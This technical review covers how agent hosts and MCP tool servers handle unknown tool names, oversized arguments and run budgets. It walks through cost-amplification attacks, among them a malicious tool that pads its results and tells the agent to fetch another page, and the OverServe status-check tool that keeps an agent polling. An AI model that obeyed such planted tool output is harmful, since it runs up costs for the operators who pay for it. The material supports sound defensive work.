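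The strictest policy is to look up the name first and discard the rest of the call if there is no match. This works best on a tool server that outsiders can reach, where a client may send a made-up name with a very large argument and there is no reason to help that client correct its mistake.

The tool's name and arguments arrive in the same JSON body, so the server usually has to read and parse the body to find the name. According to its list of changes, the July 2026 version of MCP requires HTTP requests to include an `Mcp-Name` header. If this header contains the tool's name, the server can refuse an unknown tool before reading the body. However, a client can put a valid name in the header and an invented one in the body, so the server still has to check that the two names match and limit the size of the body.

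A host can do something similar with a model's output. When a provider streams a response, the tool's name usually arrives before the arguments. The host could cancel the response as soon as it sees an unknown name, instead of letting the model write a 128,000-token file for a tool that doesn't exist. But the host would lose any other calls the model was about to write in the same response.

If the host discards the call without explanation, the model doesn't learn what went wrong and may make the same mistake again.

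### Answering with a list of valid tools

Returning a short error lets the model correct itself. This works best when an honest mistake is likely and the host has few tools. In Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, an unknown name produces a message that lists the available tools and asks the model to try again, according to Pydantic's *Retries*.

Listing 20 tool names in the error message takes perhaps 100 tokens. Listing 500 would take thousands, and each mistake would add the list to the transcript again. The model already has the current tools in its input, so a host with many tools can list just a few names similar to the unknown one. A server answering a direct client should list only the tools the client has permission to use.

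The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't guarantee that the model will see an unknown-tool error. Its specification classes this as a protocol error, with the code -32602, because models are less likely to be able to fix it. Hosts may show protocol errors to the model, but they don't have to. The specification recommends that hosts show the model errors from the tool itself, such as a date in the wrong format.

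Implementations handle unknown tools differently. In early 2026, DePasqualeOrg, who was developing an MCP library for Swift, reported that the official Python library returned unknown tools as failed tool results instead. This departs from the specification but makes the model more likely to see the error. Narrative's documentation gives a different error code, -32601. A host that recognises unknown tools only by error code may therefore miss some.

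The AI SDK also sends failed calls back to the model at the next step, if the developer allows several steps. Its documentation suggests telling the application's user that the model tried to call an unknown tool, using a fixed sentence, which can't repeat a long name.

### Repairing the name

The host can replace an unknown name with a similar valid one instead of refusing the call. This helps most when the model has written a long, correct argument under a slightly wrong name. If the model writes a full-length file at GPT-6 Astra's output cap and calls `WriteFile` instead of `write_file`, refusing the call could cost $6.40 to generate the same text again.

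aisdk's *repair_tool_call* (2026), part of a package for the R programming language, makes only this kind of repair. It turns `GetWeather` into `get_weather`, for example, and sends any call it can't repair to a special tool for invalid calls.

With looser matching, an agent can run the wrong tool. Suppose it has to deactivate a former employee's account, but an administrator has just removed the tool `deactivate_user`. The nearest remaining name is `reactivate_user`, which differs by one letter and takes the same argument, a user's ID. The repaired call would pass the schema check and do the opposite of the original call.

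Iyer tested a matcher that accepts any name within one character of a real one. It accepted 33% of the invented names on the artificial set of tools and 30.5% on tools modelled on API-Bank, a public benchmark. Some of those names may have been matched to the intended tool, but the matcher can't distinguish correct matches from wrong ones.

Checking the arguments afterwards helps only if the two tools take different arguments. In another of Iyer's tests, 400 calls combined one tool's name with another tool's arguments, and 61 of them (15%) passed the schema check. On the API-Bank tools, which shared fewer field names, 1.5% passed.

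When a host uses several MCP servers, even an exact name may not identify a single tool. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and a host that guesses between them may send the user's data to the wrong company. The MCP specification recommends that hosts tell such tools apart, for example by prefixing each name with a server identifier.

Another argument against silent repair is its longer-term effect on training. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that a model trained with software that quietly fixes its mistakes still earns its reward, so training does little to discourage them. He is writing about invented parameter names, but the same reasoning would apply to tool names. People outside the companies that train models can't easily tell whether this has made the models worse.

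The AI SDK lets developers supply their own repair function, and one of its examples leaves unknown names unrepaired, which is a sensible default. A host that does repair names should accept only differences in capitalisation or punctuation, require exactly one match, and tell the model which tool it ran. If a long argument arrives under a doubtful name, the host could hold it briefly and ask the model to confirm the tool. This avoids guessing and saves the model from generating the argument again.

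### When one bad name blocks every later request

An unknown name can also make the next request fail. Jourdelune, a developer writing on LangChain's forum, traced an agent's random crashes to this problem. The Mistral model occasionally wrote a tool name containing a forbidden character. LangChain reported the invalid call to the model and sent the next request with the bad call still in the transcript. Mistral's service checked the names in the transcript and rejected the whole request.

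Retrying doesn't fix this, because the host sends the same transcript each time. An overlong name should have the same effect, since the error message also gives a maximum length of 256 characters.

A name can cause this failure even if its format is valid. Groq, which hosts models, returned the call to `brave_search` and then rejected the next request because that call was in the history. The name contained only letters and an underscore, but it matched no tool.

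Jourdelune's solution renames every malformed call to `invalid_tool_call` before each request. The new name satisfies Mistral's format rules, but a provider that requires every name in the transcript to match a tool might still reject it. The renamed call keeps its original arguments. If the transcript has no error message for that call yet, the code adds one that quotes the original name and all the arguments, so a large argument appears twice. A fixed error message would avoid the second copy, and the host could remove the first by replacing the call's arguments with an empty object.

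Providers also differ in which tool names they accept. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a developer reports that OpenAI refused a tool with a 66-character name because its limit was 64, although MCP allows 128. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* describes the same limit in Claude, where a single longer name reportedly breaks the whole session. Both reports concern registered tools, so the failure comes at the start of a run. But a host that adds server identifiers to names, or moves a transcript between providers, needs to keep every name within the lowest limit that applies.

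### What rejection cannot do

Checking the tool name does not catch an oversized argument to a real tool. A call to `write_file` with ten million characters passes the check, and only a size limit on the argument or the request will stop it.

Rejection can also start a retry loop. By default, Pydantic AI allows one retry for each tool and counts retries by name. An invented name gets its own count, so a model that invents a different name each time never runs out of retries. Any large arguments in those calls also accumulate in the transcript unless the host removes them. Counting retries by name is the same mistake as using the name as a metrics label, because the number of counters then depends on the model's output. The host should count all unknown names together and end the run when the total reaches a fixed maximum.

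## The case for governing the whole run

A size limit applies to a single value, and an output cap applies to a single response. An agent can stay within both for an hour and still run up a large bill, because each call adds to a transcript that the model processes again on the next call. Engineers who want to govern the whole run propose that the host keep bulk data out of the transcript and give the run a budget that retries don't reset.

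### How small amounts add up

SC Media quotes an example from OWASP's 2026 guidance in which one turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100, as the transcript grows. If the cost rose evenly, the 100 turns would cost about $25 in total, yet no single request would trigger a rate limit. The server that asked for useless lists exploited the same gap in limits that check each request separately.

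*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. Its full catalogue of 110 entries also includes requests for missing budget features and similar reports. Retry loops account for 27 of the 110 entries, growing context for 13 and stored data for another 13. The largest documented loss was about $2,150.

Khan searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across projects but not how common they are. The counts by cause are also rough, since two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately.

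### One malicious tool, many paid calls

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker can cost an operator through tool results that stay in the transcript. In their threat model, the attacker controls only the output of one remote tool that the agent already has permission to call. The attacker has no login, no access to the victim's machine and no control over the model or its provider.

Suppose the user asks for a report on a data breach. A tool returns a plausible but partial answer, padded with extra text, and an instruction to continue on page two. The host keeps this result in the context, so when the model requests page two, the provider charges for page one again. The host would also keep a long tool argument in the context, and the provider would charge for it again on each later call.

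The researchers tested six versions of the attack:

- The tool returns similar padding every time.
- The padding changes its format and length.
- Each tool sends the agent to another tool.
- The results start small and grow later.
- The results ask the model to write long analyses.
- The server enlarges its results for as long as the agent keeps calling, while trying to stay below any limit.

The first and third versions used blocks of 400 to 1,000 tokens, so a 4 MB limit on each message would not have stopped those blocks.

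The amplification factor is the total number of input tokens in a session divided by the number in its first call, which was tiny because the user's request was only 2 to 10 tokens long. Across 243 sessions with six model families, the highest factor was 14,293, in an attack on Mistral Large. Harmless sessions with that model had a median factor of 23.7. If their first calls were similar in size, the worst attack used about 600 times as much input as a typical harmless session.

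The 69 attack sessions with available prices cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025.

Some models stopped early, but an operator can't rely on this. With Llama 3.3 70B, the simplest attack always ended within two turns, with an average factor of 22.6. On the same model, the version that started small reached 385.7, and another version usually failed but once reached 2,436.

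### Passing a reference instead of the data

A host can avoid most re-reading by keeping the data out of the transcript. In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) put a wrapper around each tool. When a tool produces a large result, the wrapper stores it in the host's memory and gives the model a short reference, which the model can pass as the argument of its next call. The next tool's wrapper then fetches the stored value and runs the tool on it, so the tool needs no changes.

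In the main test, one tool outputs a molecule as a grid of 2,097,152 numbers, and a second tool takes such a grid as its argument and finds similar molecules. Without references, the model would have to read the whole grid and write it out again, which no current output cap allows. With references, the task took an average of 1,234 tokens over 50 runs. The researchers estimate that the grid alone would have brought the total without references to 20.8 million tokens, but that run fails before completing the task, so the ratio between the two figures is little guide to the difference in ordinary work.

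A smaller test gives a fairer comparison, because both approaches completed it. The agent extracted the text of a product safety sheet and passed it to a tool that lists ingredients. References cut average token use from 6,411 to 842 and the time from 43 seconds to 11.

References save less when the model composes the text itself, such as a new file, because it must write that text out at least once. The host can then replace the argument with a reference, as Deep Agents does with old write and edit calls.

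A model also can't reason about data it has never seen. Labate and colleagues leave reading selected parts to future work. *Memex(RL)* (2026) describes a compromise in which the transcript keeps a short indexed summary and the agent can use the index to retrieve the full text. The agent still has to request it, and Petrova and colleagues found no agent that requested the second part of a shortened result.

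### Compressing history instead of deleting it

Some data has to stay in the transcript in some form. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026) tested an agent that spent 40 rounds trying to speed up a slow program. One version put every earlier program and its timing into each prompt. The other sent the best program so far, recent results and short notes, and kept only the latest 20 messages.

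The compact version used about 627,000 tokens instead of 1.28 million and made the program about as fast. Most of the history was code the model had written, so this test is more relevant to tool arguments than most of the research. In a second test, where each round added only a few settings and scores, the compact version used 90% fewer tokens. Jabbarvaziri ran each test three times, with one small model and no attacker.

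Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old tool results:

- **Full:** the host keeps every result.
- **Drop:** the host keeps the current result and replaces each earlier one with a note saying where it came from.
- **Compress:** the host replaces each earlier result with a short list of facts, which a program extracts by fixed rules without calling a model.

The experiments used two sets of 12 tasks and models on two services, Groq and Mistral. In the first set, every new result repeated the useful facts so far and added padding, so the older results were redundant. On Mistral, keeping the full history cost 35.9% more than deleting it and 30.0% more than compressing it. On Groq, it cost 22.3% more than deleting it and 21.2% more than compressing it.

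In the second set, each result contained one record that the agent needed for its final answer. Deletion succeeded on only 2 of 12 tasks with each provider. Compression succeeded on 10 of 12 with Mistral and 11 of 12 with Groq. Keeping the full history succeeded on at least 10 of 12 with each.

Keeping the full history typically added about a hundredth of a cent to the cost of a session, although the difference would grow quickly in longer sessions. Caching made the increase in cost smaller than the increase in tokens. On Mistral, keeping the full history used 46% more input tokens than deletion in the first set but cost only 35.9% more.

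Compression probably did so well partly because the facts in the tasks were in a predictable format. A rule-based program can copy an order number from a labelled field more easily than it can identify which sentence of a long report will matter ten steps later.

### Four checks before each model call

Compression shortens each record but doesn't limit the number of calls an agent can make. Before each further call to the model, Zhang and colleagues therefore have the host check the prompt's size and growth, the number of tool calls and the money spent. They tested three settings.

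| Check | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens, per session and per turn | 20,000 and 8,000 | 50,000 and 20,000 | 200,000 and 100,000 |
| Growth since the last call, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls, per turn and in total | 2 and 10 | 3 and 15 | 5 and 30 |
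| Spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The multiple applies only if the prompt has grown by more than 2,000 tokens. If a run starts with a 500-token prompt and a result adds 2,500 tokens, the addition is five times the first prompt, so the moderate setting stops the run. If the first prompt had 5,000 tokens, the run would continue after the same result.

The growth check covers arguments too, because the next prompt contains the model's last tool call. But like a size limit, it acts only after the operator has paid for the output, and it doesn't distinguish padding from useful content. For example, writing a 50 KB file in a single call takes about 12,500 tokens, which would exceed the moderate limit.

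The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks under each of the three settings, and the checks stopped all 123 replays. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, but the researchers also built seven sequences to test each check, most of which stayed below the growth limits. One added 9,999 tokens at every turn, just under the moderate threshold. The limit on prompt size stopped it at the third turn, after it had cost $0.103. The most expensive sequence cost $0.105, slightly over the $0.10 cap, because the spending check can block the next call but can't undo the last one.

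The checks stopped 23 of 25 live attacks before the next model call. The provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large, which slightly supports plain size limits.

A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens blocked all six types of attack in the replays and interrupted none of 1,050 harmless runs. The moderate growth check interrupted two, and the researchers later adjusted it to interrupt none. The adjusted check stopped attacks at turn 2.33 on average, after 5.1% of what they would otherwise have cost, while the ceiling stopped them at turn 4.67, after 26.1%.

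A developer could reasonably accept that drawback for the ceiling's simplicity. But the harmless runs averaged only about three turns, so they hardly test the ceiling. By default, Anthropic's feature for trimming old results doesn't start until the input passes 100,000 tokens, five times the ceiling.

### Letting the budget grow with progress

Fixed limits worked poorly on long tasks. The moderate limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 of the researchers' harmless workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then changed the rule to account for the growth of the history. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and the four checks together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But the $0.10 spending cap stopped seven workflows before they finished.

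Zhang and colleagues then tried a cap that rises with progress. A run starts with a cap of $0.10, which the host raises to $0.13 after verifying seven of the task's ten milestones and to $0.16 after verifying all ten. The host doesn't count claims of progress from the model or a tool.

The experiment covered 24 workflows under each policy with one model, Mistral Small 4. With progress-based spending, 22 workflows succeeded and none were interrupted, compared with 13 successes and nine interruptions under the fixed cap. The average session cost $0.113 with progress-based spending and $0.099 with the fixed cap.

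This comparison doesn't show how much the milestones helped. Finishing a workflow typically cost more than $0.10, so a fixed cap of $0.16 might have worked as well. Milestones should help more against an attacker, who would have to complete real work to unlock the extra money, but the researchers didn't test attacks in these runs. They also turned off the other three checks to isolate the effect of spending.

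Caching also affected the result. Fixed-cap runs succeeded in 4 of 12 cases when they came first, before the provider had cached the workflow's text, and in 9 of 12 when they came second. Progress-based spending succeeded in 11 of 12 either way. The same dollar limit can therefore allow different amounts of work depending on what the provider has cached. The researchers withheld the code and data to prevent misuse, so nobody outside the team can rerun the experiments yet.

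### A search for limits in public code

Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public repositories that contain MCP servers or software for carrying MCP messages. They looked for code patterns that suggest a limit on tokens, request rates, turns and calls, or spending. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) had any of these. Of those, 67 had one kind of limit, four had two or three, and none had all four. The researchers checked 20 repositories with a match and 20 without by hand, and agreed with the search each time.

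The search would miss a limit in a reverse proxy or a hosting platform. It also covered mostly tool servers, although the researchers argue that the host should enforce these limits. A tool server has no access to the host's transcript or bill, so there is little reason to build a spending cap into it. The finding is a reason not to expect protection from the server, but it doesn't show how many hosts lack a budget.

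### Budgets that retries cannot renew

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues add stricter accounting. The host divides a task into fixed steps before the agent starts. Each step gets one allowance of tokens, and the agent can't get another by retrying, restarting, changing its plan or renaming the step. Once the host verifies a step's outcome, unused tokens go back to the run's general budget.

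The host reserves tokens before every model call. If the prompt has 40,000 tokens and the model may write up to 16,000, the host reserves 56,000. If the model writes only 500, the host records 40,500 as used and returns 15,500 to the step. If the connection fails and the host can't tell whether the call ran, it keeps the reservation and doesn't retry until it has checked.

Because of these reservations, a step needs more credit than it will use. The minimum allowance is the largest value of

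S + q

at any call in the step, where S is the number of tokens already spent and q is the reservation for the next call. If three calls each use 20,000 tokens but each need a reservation of 35,000, the third requires 40,000 + 35,000 = 75,000, even though the step uses only 60,000. The researchers estimate these needs from harmless runs, separately for each model and type of task, and add a margin.

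If a reservation doesn't fit, the host refuses the call rather than quietly lowering the output limit, which could cut an argument short. Between steps, the host replaces the finished step's conversation with a short structured record. If that record is too long, the host refuses to continue rather than silently truncate permissions or unfinished duties.

Reserving in advance ties up credit. Khan built a similar system whose simplest estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer brought the estimates close to it, but added roughly one to two seconds per call. This delay might be acceptable for an agent that works for an hour, but probably not for a chat.

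Several agents can also overspend a shared budget if each checks the balance before any of the others has spent from it. In Khan's test of this mistake, an unprotected program exceeded its cap in all 30 runs, while a version that let only one agent update the balance at a time never did. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires budgets to add up when one agent delegates work to another. *Concordat* (2026), a system that controls how agents interact, subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent agent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a helper.

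The guarantee depends on the provider keeping billed output within the requested limit. Khan warns that with some reasoning models, providers bill for hidden reasoning beyond that limit, so a reservation can be too small. *Bounded Autonomy* assumes that the provider enforces the limit, and the host ends the run if a bill exceeds the reservation.

### What the budget saved under attack

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of an agent on 127 customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking or a retail order. One had the budgets, checks and recovery, and the other followed the same steps without them. With no attack, both versions succeeded on 76% of tasks using the Qwen model and used almost the same number of tokens, so the accounting added little overhead.

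The table shows the heaviest version of each attack with Qwen.

| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Saving | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four injected messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 14 points lower |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of added text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 5 points higher |

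The 76.9% saving is the best result for this approach, and DeepSeek's was similar at about 74%. It isn't clear that the run budget accounts for all of the saving. With the controls on, token use stayed between 201,400 and 219,300 whether the attacker added 64 KiB or 512 KiB. A limit on the size of each result, which the framework also has, would produce the same pattern. A budget that interrupts the step and restarts it without the bulky result could also explain it. The researchers didn't test the limit and the budget separately.

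Under repeated injection, the controls saved 22.5% of the tokens, but only 43% of tasks succeeded, compared with 57% without them. That is about 18 more failures out of 127 tasks. An operator whose tasks are worth more than a few cents each would lose money by using the controls in this case.

This attack was also weaker than its name, "persistent context amplification", suggests. Four messages of 128 KiB come to about 131,000 tokens at four bytes per token, but they raised the unprotected agent's token use by only about 95,000. Some tasks may have received fewer than four messages, and repetitive text can take fewer tokens than usual. There was little sign that the agent re-read the messages repeatedly, which is how long transcripts come to use so many tokens.

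In the error-loop experiment, the host intercepted up to four tool calls in each task and, instead of running the tool, returned a false timeout with advice to retry. The controls reduced use by only 5.1%, partly because the four short errors had raised the unprotected agent's use by only about a fifth, leaving little waste to prevent. The agent succeeded on 48% of tasks with the controls and 43% without them, a difference of about six tasks that could be due to chance. With DeepSeek, the controls lowered success under the heaviest error attack.

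The experiment didn't test errors that follow a large argument. If an agent wrote a 16,000-token argument and repeated it after each of four false timeouts, the retries would add 64,000 output tokens. A budget that doesn't reset on each retry should help more in that case.

### Recovery from a separate reserve

A strict budget can help an attacker by ending a task that could have finished. *Bounded Autonomy* therefore reserves 10% of the run's tokens for recovery. All interrupted steps share this pool, which is never refilled, and the host allows at most three recovery attempts per run. With a cap of 1 million tokens, recovery can use at most 100,000, however many steps fail.

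Before a recovery attempt, the host checks what the interrupted step has already done. If the agent issued a refund before it ran out of tokens, the host keeps that result and doesn't issue the refund again. If the host can't establish whether the refund went through, it doesn't allow a retry. For a recovery attempt, the host gives the model a fresh context built from verified facts, without the suspect text.

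| Attack, all intensities | Interrupted steps that recovered | Recovery pool used | Task success with recovery | Task success without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected messages | 77% | 39% | 58% | 21% |
| Large results | 81% | 19% | 64% | 23% |
| False timeouts | 59% | 32% | 55% | 31% |

The first column counts only the steps that the host admitted to recovery.

The last column shows the risk of adopting a run budget alone. Without recovery, the defence limited resource use, but most tasks failed. Recovery more than doubled the success rate under the first two attacks and used less than 40% of the reserved tokens.

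### Objections to run budgets

An attacker can use up a budget on purpose. The budget still limits the operator's spending, but the task fails, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If several users share one budget, a single malicious document can stop everyone's work, so each user or task needs a separate allowance. A limit on each run also doesn't limit the number of runs. If each run is capped at $0.10, an attacker who can start 100,000 runs can still cost the operator $10,000, and only a limit on the account would stop that.

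Recovery and progress-based spending reduce the number of legitimate tasks that a budget interrupts, but both require the host to detect progress. That is fairly easy in customer service, where a database shows whether an order has changed. It is much harder when an agent researches a question or writes a report. The host could count pages or sources, but a malicious document could supply plenty of both. An operator could ask a person before extending the budget, if somebody is available.

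Both systems also assume that the attacker hasn't compromised the host, and *Bounded Autonomy* requires every model and tool call to pass through one controlled gateway, which alone holds the credentials. A company that runs its own customer-service agent can arrange this, but it is harder with a personal assistant such as OpenClaw, because a malicious script that finds the model provider's API key can make calls that the host never counts.

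Storage needs its own limit, and references make this more urgent. Each grid in the molecule test takes about 8.4 MB if the host stores every number in four bytes, so about 500 grids would fill 4 GB of memory if the host never deleted any. At 1,234 tokens per task, creating them would take about 617,000 tokens. That would cost about $31 even if every token were billed at GPT-6 Astra's output price, while filling the same memory with model-written text would cost about $50,000. Labate and colleagues describe no limit on how much their host may store.

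*Agent libOS* (2026) extends the run budget to these resources. Its host tracks the bytes the agent reads from and writes to disk, the bytes it exchanges with MCP servers, processor time and peak memory, along with tool and model calls. But files can outlast the run that created them, so a thousand runs that each stay within a 100 MB allowance can still leave 100 GB on a disk.

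## Where the positions part: what to limit, and who should enforce it

Engineers who agree that large arguments cause trouble still disagree about whether length is the right quantity to limit, since a short argument can also trigger a lot of work. They also disagree about whether the model provider, the host, the tool server or the storage system should enforce the limits.

### Short arguments that cause a lot of work

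Suppose a tool finds restaurants within a given radius. Changing the radius from 10 km to 1000 km adds two characters to the argument but makes the search area about 10,000 times as large.

Dates have the same problem. If a tool returns one sensor reading per minute, a request for one day returns 1,440 readings and a request for ten years returns about 5.26 million. At 100 bytes per reading, the responses are 144 KB and 526 MB, although both requests consist of two ten-character dates.

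A file's address doesn't show how large the file is. Some test files in the AgentDoS study were about 30 GB, and an agent needs only a short web address to start downloading one. References, the usual remedy for long arguments, have the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests that a server return a short identifier for data it keeps between calls, such as a shopping basket. Its example identifier has ten characters, but an identifier of that length could refer to gigabytes of data.

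The usual ZIP method can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 1 MB argument, which holds about 750 KB of binary data in Base64, could expand to roughly 750 MB when decompressed. An argument that contains code can produce even more data, since a Python expression of about ten characters can build a string of a billion letters.

Checking even a short argument against a schema can take a lot of computation, because the schema can combine many alternatives and conditions and a program may have to test the argument against all of them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore recommends bounds such as a maximum schema depth, a cap on the number of subschemas or a time limit for each check. A host needs these bounds because the tool server's operator writes the schema.

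### OverServe: a tool with no arguments

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a company that sells an agent by subscription and itself pays for the model and tool calls. The attacker is a customer who can also propose new tools for the agent, and the attack doesn't depend on tool arguments.

The attacker submits a tool that reports whether a background job, such as syncing a staff directory, has finished. The attacker then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the job has finished before stopping. The tool returns the true status, and its output contains no instruction to call it again. But if new updates keep arriving, the job stays unfinished and the agent keeps checking.

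A language model writes each tool and its prompt. Language model reviewers judge the code and the prompt, and a separate test confirms that the tool reports completion within two calls after the updates stop. The researchers then test an agent on each pair, with the job either finished or still pending.

In one example, the agent had to create a channel in a team's workspace and post a message. In the baseline, where the job was finished, it made five calls, including one to the status tool. When the job was pending, it made 42 calls, 8.4 times as many, and 38 of them went to the status tool, which takes no arguments. Each condition had only two runs.

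Both attacked runs ended because they reached their limit of 40 turns. On the same task with a similar tool and a limit of 200 steps, the agent made 200 calls instead of five, or 40 times as many. The increase in these runs mostly reflects how long the host let the agent continue.

The attack needs both the tool and the prompt. In a control experiment where the agent had the tool but only the original prompt, it made four calls and never used the tool. In another, updates stopped after the tenth, and the agent finished normally after a median of 37 calls. When the tool checked only for the version of the directory that existed at its first call, the agent finished after a median of 22 calls, even though newer updates were still pending. Developers of legitimate status tools could use the same design to give the agent a fixed target.

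The largest increase in requests was by a factor of 93.88, from 29 to about 2,700, with Claude Sonnet 5 on AppWorld, a benchmark for coding agents. The researchers allowed 60 interactions with the environment per run, so the agent averaged at least about 45 requests per interaction, probably by writing loops. Limiting the agent's turns does little to limit the requests that code makes between turns.

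These are selected tasks on simulated backends, and some of the reported figures come from the largest attacked run. Across five sets of business tasks, the geometric mean was 10.3, ranging from 4.07 for Sonnet to 19.3 for Qwen. Call counts can also exaggerate the cost. In a comparison of 12 attacked runs with normal ones, total tokens rose by a median factor of 8.7, or an estimated 1.62 when re-read text is counted once, though neither figure measures the amount billed.

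A limit on argument length would not affect this attack. The host could cap the number of calls to each tool or require a minimum wait between status checks. It could also check the status itself in ordinary code and call the model only when the status changes.

### When code writes the arguments

In the Clawdrain experiment, two models wrote scripts to generate long lists instead of writing the lists out. Model providers now offer a similar method, called programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes code that calls the tools.

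According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes Python code that runs in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. The code can call the developer's tools as functions. When it does, the code pauses and Anthropic sends the host a tool call with the arguments. The host runs the tool and returns the result to the code. The model receives only the code's final output, not these intermediate results.

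The output cap limits the code a model writes, but that code can build a much longer argument. Suppose a tool needs a 10 MB argument. Writing it directly would take the model about 2.5 million tokens, which means at least 20 responses at a cap of 128,000 tokens and a cost of $50 at Claude Opus 5.5's rate. A script that builds the same text might take 100 tokens, which would cost a fifth of a cent. Container time would add less than half a cent, at $0.05 an hour with a five-minute minimum once the free monthly allowance runs out.

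Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists the container's limits as 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and one processor, with 90 seconds for each block of Python code in this mode. If memory were the only limit, an argument could be about 10,000 times as long as the 512 KB that a model can write at the output cap. Anthropic's guide to programmatic calling gives no maximum argument size, and other parts of the service may reject arguments much smaller than that.

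Developers have good reasons to use the feature. In Anthropic's example, a script looks up the expenses of 20 employees and returns only those who exceeded their budgets, which keeps hundreds of kilobytes out of the model's context. On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, the feature cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. But it raised costs by about 8% on customer-service tasks where the model made only one or two sequential calls per turn.

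Programmatic calling can also reduce how much text the model has to regenerate after a rejection. If a host refuses a 512 KB argument that the model wrote directly, the model may have to generate the text again. With programmatic calling, the code receives the error and, if the model wrote it to do so, can split the data into smaller parts. The code could also retry in a loop, so the host still has to count calls. Anthropic counts each call toward the account's rate limit.

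The host also loses a check, because Anthropic's strict mode for matching calls to their schemas doesn't work with programmatic calling. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature that uses JavaScript. OpenAI tells developers to check arguments and permissions for every call, including calls from a program that OpenAI runs, and recommends direct calls by default for actions that write data or need approval.

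### What a length limit still protects

Supporters of length limits can accept all of these examples. A server needs memory to parse every byte it receives and storage for every byte it saves, whatever operation the argument specifies, and a maximum length bounds both. It also does so for arguments built by code, as long as the host or the tool server measures the arguments it receives instead of relying on the output cap.

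Length limits also require little knowledge of the tool, whereas a developer setting a maximum radius has to know that 50 km is generous for restaurants and far too small for flights. Some limits on meaning can't be expressed in a schema. Standard JSON Schema can set a maximum for a number but can't compare two fields, so the tool's own code has to check the gap between two dates.

The cases therefore need different additions to a length limit.

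| Case | What a length limit bounds | What else needs a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large radius or date range | The text of the request | The radius or time span, the rows returned, the query's running time |
| Web address or reference | The address or identifier | The size of the data behind it |
| Compressed file | The compressed data | The expanded size, the number of files, archives inside archives |
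| Code | The source text | Memory, processor time, disk space, output |
| Repeated status check | Almost nothing | Calls per run, the wait between checks |
| Argument built by code | The argument, if the host or server measures it | The rate of calls, total bytes per run |

Software has to measure some of these while it works because, for example, the expanded size stated in a compressed file can be false.

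Under the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts should show the model out-of-range errors. If a 1,000 km radius is over the limit, the model can then correct it in a few tokens, far fewer than it would need to rewrite a long argument.

Operators could test how much argument length matters by recording it for each call, along with processor time, peak memory and bytes written. If the calls that used the most resources mostly had short arguments, developers should work on value and time limits first. If long arguments dominated memory and storage use, the case for length limits would be stronger. Attack studies can't settle this, because researchers choose which weakness to test. Public incident reports would help if they gave the argument's length and the resource that ran out.

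What to limit probably differs between tools. A note-taking tool does little with its argument except store it, so length predicts most of the resource use, while a mapping tool may receive only a few numbers.

### Who has the information to enforce a limit

Each party handles a different part of a tool call.

| Party | Information it has | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text the model writes, the account's usage | Load on the tool server, requests from direct clients |
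| Host | The transcript, every tool call in the run, the run's cost | The tool server's free memory, the database's limits, requests from direct clients |
| Tool server | Each request it receives, the meaning of the arguments, its own load | The transcript, the model bill, calls to other servers |
| Storage system | The final size of each record, the space left | The user's request, often whether the action has already happened |

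The provider can act earliest, but it doesn't know whether 300 KB is reasonable for a particular tool. The storage system acts last, when the operator has already paid for the tokens and the tool may have done something irreversible. But a storage limit applies however the data arrived.

OverServe supports enforcement by the host, because the host can count repeated calls, such as 38 identical ones in a single run. Reviewed separately, the tool looks like an honest status check and the prompt looks like a reasonable request. Yu and colleagues ran five scanners on 22 of their tools and got no alerts, although the scanners were not given the prompts. A research detector that looks for mismatches between a tool's description and its code flagged three.

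A tool server may be unable to count calls by run. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions and requires servers to process each request independently. An open connection doesn't represent a conversation, so a server that receives 38 status checks can't tell from the connection whether they came from one run or 38. It can count requests by login. A client may also attach a trace identifier that links its calls, but the identifier is optional, and a hostile client could change it with each call.

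When requests are independent, the client may also have to send the same argument more than once. In Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), if a tool needs an answer from the user before it can finish, the server returns a question and the client repeats the original call with the answer added. The client then sends a 3 MB argument twice, or more often if the server needs several rounds of answers.

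The host can't protect a tool server from a client that connects to it directly, so the two vulnerable MCP libraries needed their own limits. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises developers to enforce access rights somewhere they control instead of relying on the calling agent to behave well. The same reasoning applies to argument size, though the advice doesn't cover it.

### What MCP requires of each side

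The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification divides the duties between the server and the client, which is the part of the host that connects to the server. Servers "MUST" validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. Clients "SHOULD" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the arguments before sending them, validate results, set timeouts and log tool use. In technical standards, "should" is weaker than "must" because it allows exceptions for good reasons.

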